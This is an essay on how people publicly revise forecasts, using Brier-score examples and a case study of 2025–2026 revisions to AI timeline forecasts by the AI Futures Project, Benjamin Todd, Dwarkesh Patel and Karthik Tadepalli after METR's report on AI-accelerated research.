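Banning the word "updated" would achieve little, because people explain errors away without it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock listed the defences he heard from experts whose forecasts had failed. Some said they had been almost right, or that only the timing was off. Others said that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or that theirs was the right mistake to make. Any of these can be true, but experts whose forecasts only just came true seldom say they were almost wrong. "I updated" is more honest than most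 of these defences because it at least concedes that the view has changed, whereas an expert who claims to have been "almost right" can keep the old theory.

The most serious complaint about "updated" is that it describes a belief and leaves out the people who acted on it. In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry, killing seven astronauts, after foam struck its wing during launch. Wayne Hale, a NASA manager, wrote to his colleagues that he had "the opportunity and the information" to act and failed to use it. Hale was confessing to negligence, so Galef too would expect contrition.

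Cases where nobody was negligent are harder. Suppose a financial adviser gives sensible advice, a client follows it, and new figures show that it was mistaken. The adviser has nothing to be ashamed of and may owe no compensation, but still has to tell the client, who may have time to limit the loss. The negligence condition doesn't cover this duty because it is a rule about guilt. Rohrer and colleagues give a small example of what happens when a revision doesn't reach the people relying on the old view. In 2018 a German weekly newspaper repeated a finding that had already been corrected. Once someone alerted the journalist, she published her own correction within a month.

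An opposite worry is that a community which prizes changing one's mind will reward people for being seen to do it. In the LessWrong thread *Where do I most obviously still need to say "oops"?*, a poster who took pride in admitting mistakes asked readers to point out more of them. One commenter replied that such requests looked like a bid for status, and that taking pride in admitting error is "a goal different from being right in the first place". A person with that goal might give up a good project because defending it would look stubborn.

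Outsiders don't always reward yielding. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s in which onlookers thought less of people who gave way after a brief argument, though their persuaders thought more of them. The Facebook experiments don't show that yielding is good in general either, because the researchers made sure that the user who conceded had the weaker case.

### Answering for the method and for the result

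Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability means answering for whether the judgment proved right. Galef's negligence condition is a form of process accountability. It protects careful people from blame for bad luck, but it depends on someone who can tell good reasoning from bad.

For *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led people to share knowledge that helped others forecast better. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and they were better at sharing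 knowledge than those who answered only for outcomes.

A scored record is a form of outcome accountability that leaves people free to update. The table gives the Brier score for the manager who was 70% sure that a project would finish on time and later dropped to 37%, assuming for simplicity that the drop came in one step and the project finished late. The score is calculated from the probability the manager gave to a late finish and averaged over the days the question was open (lower is better).

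| Forecast of an on-time finish | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% throughout | 2 × (1 − 0.30)² | 0.98 |
| 70% for half the time, then 37% | (0.98 + 0.27) ÷ 2 | 0.63 |
| 37% throughout | 2 × (1 − 0.63)² | 0.27 |

Updating improved the manager's score by 0.35 points, but the weeks at 70% still left it 0.36 points worse than a forecast of 37% from the start would have. If the manager had waited until the last tenth of the period to revise, the score would have been about 0.91, hardly better than never revising. The old forecast counts towards the score whether or not the manager apologises for it, and however the manager describes the change.

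The score doesn't show that the 70% forecast was careless, since it may have been the best anyone could do at the time. Comparing the manager with other people who forecast the same project would be a better way to judge whether it was careless. The score is also the same whether the client lost an afternoon or a year's income by relying on the forecast.

### What an accountable revision includes

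A revision that meets the three complaints has to include the old view, the new view, the evidence for the change, any fault in the method and the consequences for other people. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine cover all five in a short statement about a 2015 paper on women's preferences for makeup, which is in the Loss-of-Confidence Project's public collection of corrections.

| Element | What Jones and DeBruine wrote |
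|---|---|
| Old view | Women preferred attractive makeup more strongly when their testosterone was high |
| New view | The key result was no longer statistically significant |
| Evidence | A colleague using their open data questioned the analysis, and they checked it |
| Fault in method | Their statistical model did not allow the effects to differ from woman to woman, which makes false positives more likely |
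| Consequences for others | They asked the journal to retract the paper so that it would mislead fewer researchers |

Only the fault in method depends on whether someone was negligent. The other four also apply to a blameless change of mind, and they can be stated briefly. The manager could write to the client: "I told you 70% for an on-time finish. We've now missed two deadlines, and I'd say 37%. I should have checked the schedule with the suppliers before giving you a number. Please don't book the launch yet."

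## Public revisions of AI forecasts, 2025 and 2026

In 2022, people argued online over how much to trust Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI. A critic had collected predictions from earlier in Yudkowsky's career that looked dramatic and overconfident. For example, in his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. The critic concluded that Yudkowsky's current estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

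A defender replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. The critic answered that someone can be unusually original without being a good source of probabilities. That seems right, but the critic also admitted to cherry-picking the examples. Past errors are a reason to distrust a present estimate if the same habits of thought produced both. But a list of misses leaves out the hits, so it can't show how often a person errs. To measure how often someone errs, people have to publish dates and probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, and by 2025 several were doing so for AI.

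### Longer timelines, then shorter ones

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts improving itself very rapidly in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening, were later. The table shows how two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their medians for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row subtracts about a year and a half from both forecasts, the reduction given in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

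| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's move to 2033 was partly a correction of mistakes in the group's own model. Kokotajlo's move to the end of 2029 followed a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In a post from the same month, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have led to AI completing programming tasks that take a person eight hours, with 50% reliability, by August. AI hadn't reached that level, although the length of task it could manage,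 as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Someone who had allowed for even faster progress could therefore move their forecast later even though progress had sped up.

Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. The AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a central estimate from the new model. In forecasts like these, the most likely year is usually earlier than the median because the possible dates stretch far into the future. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. Readers can't tell how much a forecaster's view has changed unless the old and new forecasts use the same measure.

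The April 2026 update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It moved up the forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the faster trend, and both men now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months.

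Kokotajlo also cut the length of tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was now November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. They had estimated the date in three ways and got similar answers, which they found somewhat encouraging, and they said they felt somewhat more confident.

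### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

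Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He had predicted 23% on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the same date, and AI reached 53% a year early. The results for his other three formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, and Todd calls his estimate “woefully off”.

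He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't realized that, on the kind of curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Only misreading the curve was clearly a mistake. If the evidence at the time supported both trends equally, the halfway forecast was sensible even though it turned out to be wrong.

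The superforecasters' record on AI is poor but short. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Their older long-range forecasts are still unresolved. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 tournament they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050.

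A comment in the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's March 2025 article, gives reasons for discounting those numbers. The superforecasters made them before ChatGPT, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned their title by forecasting near-term political events. Doing well on the Good Judgment Project's questions, where usually nothing changed, may also have taught them to expect little change, which would hurt their forecasts in a field moving this fast.

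### The METR report and the November revisions

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

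Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's forecast had been the earliest, with a 50% chance of this before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive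 before 2028.

METR's report was the biggest single reason for the revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which is roughly METR's overall speed-up of two raised to the power of 0.8, AI's share. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. If a rival model had given it a 40% chance, Bayes' rule would raise the odds of that model relative to Kokotajlo's by a factor of at least ten. This evidence was much more like the curator's laboratory result than the manager's missed deadline, and a large revision was the right response if METR's estimate was sound.

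The authors said they had hurried the post out because of the urgency and wrote, “We would love to be corrected on any mistakes we made.” They thought modelling errors were possible but very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also said outright that their model had been wrong, and listed possible causes without reaching a firm view. Their three methods had agreed in August, but this was weak reassurance because all three fed into the same model.

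Dwarkesh Patel, who had been debating the subject on his podcast, announced his own change of view three days later. He wrote, “I've updated my views a ton,” in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

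Patel also relied on the METR report but gave more space to mathematics, where AI had gone from unreliable arithmetic to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. One objection is that AI is still much better at proving things than at asking deep questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which methods improve training and don't need to know why they work. His argument gives readers something to examine besides METR's redacted report. Several of the November revisions relied on that report, so treating them as independent confirmations would count the same evidence more than once.

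The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but came late. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many of them as “people fixing their failure to update previously”, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been talking about their internal pace. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

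A Defense One article from 19 November, Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, used blunter language. Its headline went on to say that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The confession in the headline has the same shortcoming as a bare “I've updated”, because it leaves out both the speaker and the earlier view.

### Resisting the rush

Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the other direction. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had become “less and less comfortable with the position I endorsed”. His new post, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), is subtitled “people are updating too quickly”.

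He argues, among other things, that METR studied the automation of AI research, and that its report has no bearing on whether automated research would soon lead to superintelligence. People who expect a long wait usually doubt that step. They argue, for instance, that progress in other fields will depend on collecting data that AI researchers don't have.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main explanation for faster progress, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before.

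Tadepalli also questioned a figure he had used himself. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli's explainer and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) had used them to show that AI's help could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli had used a figure of seven times. He later calculated that, if this were true, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models, and he doubted that the researchers would agree. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of headcount to keep the newest models, which implies that individual researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with them. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

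These objections weaken the case for 2027 but do not explain away the acceleration. If the effects of computing and AI assistance can simply be multiplied, Tadepalli's figures give 1.24 × 1.12, or about 1.4, well short of METR's central estimate of two. Respondents to the OpenAI survey also considered giving up the newest models for an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than giving up AI altogether, so their answers understate the benefit of having AI at all. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be only slightly higher than the survey implies.

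The table compares the four people or groups who announced a change.

| Who | Words used | Old view | New view or outcome | Main evidence | Fault in method named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | “I made the same mistake” | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September | Results on the forecast questions | Misread how scores grow |
| Lifland and colleagues | “Our timelines have shortened” | At most a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Probably in 2027 | METR's report | Model was wrong, cause unclear |
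| Patel | “I've updated my views a ton” | Superintelligence most of a decade away or more | By 2030 | Mathematics and METR's report | None in his opening summary |
| Tadepalli | “less and less comfortable” | METR's findings largely right | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely | OpenAI's survey, closer competition between companies | Hadn't tested what a sevenfold speed-up implied |

Patel conceals very little by saying he “updated”, because he goes on to give his old view, his new one and his evidence. People in these circles were saying “update” long before Galef's book, so their use of the word is no sign that any of them took it from her.

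### Drifting in one direction

Lifland's median moved earlier at every revision from 2021 to April 2025. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus also moved earlier, from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Yudkowsky has complained about people who update slowly in directions he could see years before. Repeated revisions in the same direction may suggest that a forecaster should have moved further at the start.

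But the rule about expected future beliefs requires only that the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probability, equal today's forecast. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within ten months, spread evenly at 2% a month. If it hasn't happened after five months, the chance is down to 11%, and after nine months it is about 2%. There is an 80% chance that the forecast will fall gradually to zero, and a 20% chance that the event will happen and the forecast will jump to 100%. The forecaster knows that next month's forecast will probably be lower, but has no reason to lower today's, because the small chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall.

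A median date can also move later simply because time passes. Someone who always sees a 10% chance of AGI in the coming year has a median between six and seven years away, and each year without AGI moves that date a year later. This could explain only part of the lengthening in Kokotajlo's timeline, because his median moved more than two years later in the nine months after *AI 2027*.

The passage of time without AGI can't by itself make a forecast date earlier, so the many revisions to earlier dates need another explanation. In July 2022 Lifland gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. By April 2025 his median was 2031, which puts the chance by 2036 above 50%. A perfectly rational forecaster who starts at 20% will reach 50% at most 40% of the time, because otherwise their average future forecast would be above 20%. A rise like Lifland's is therefore unremarkable. A rise from 1% to 50% should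 happen at most 2% of the time, so a superforecaster who made that change on AGI by 2030 would have much more to explain.

A fault in someone's forecasting is likely if they miss in the same way on many independent questions, for instance if events they rate at 20% keep happening half the time. AI forecasts are a poor test of this because they aren't very independent. If overall progress speeds up, forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue can all come out too low, so Todd's long list of misses may amount to only a few independent ones. A revision that relies on facts the forecaster already had, which is Mowshowitz's complaint, is better evidence of a fault, as is a specific error such as Todd's misreading of the curve.

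The fact that other people keep moving towards someone's view doesn't prove much either. Suppose the consensus correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and a bolder forecaster gives each of them 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the consensus moves towards the bolder forecaster, who seems to have foreseen it. But the bolder forecaster's average Brier score is 0.196, which is worse than the consensus's 0.180.
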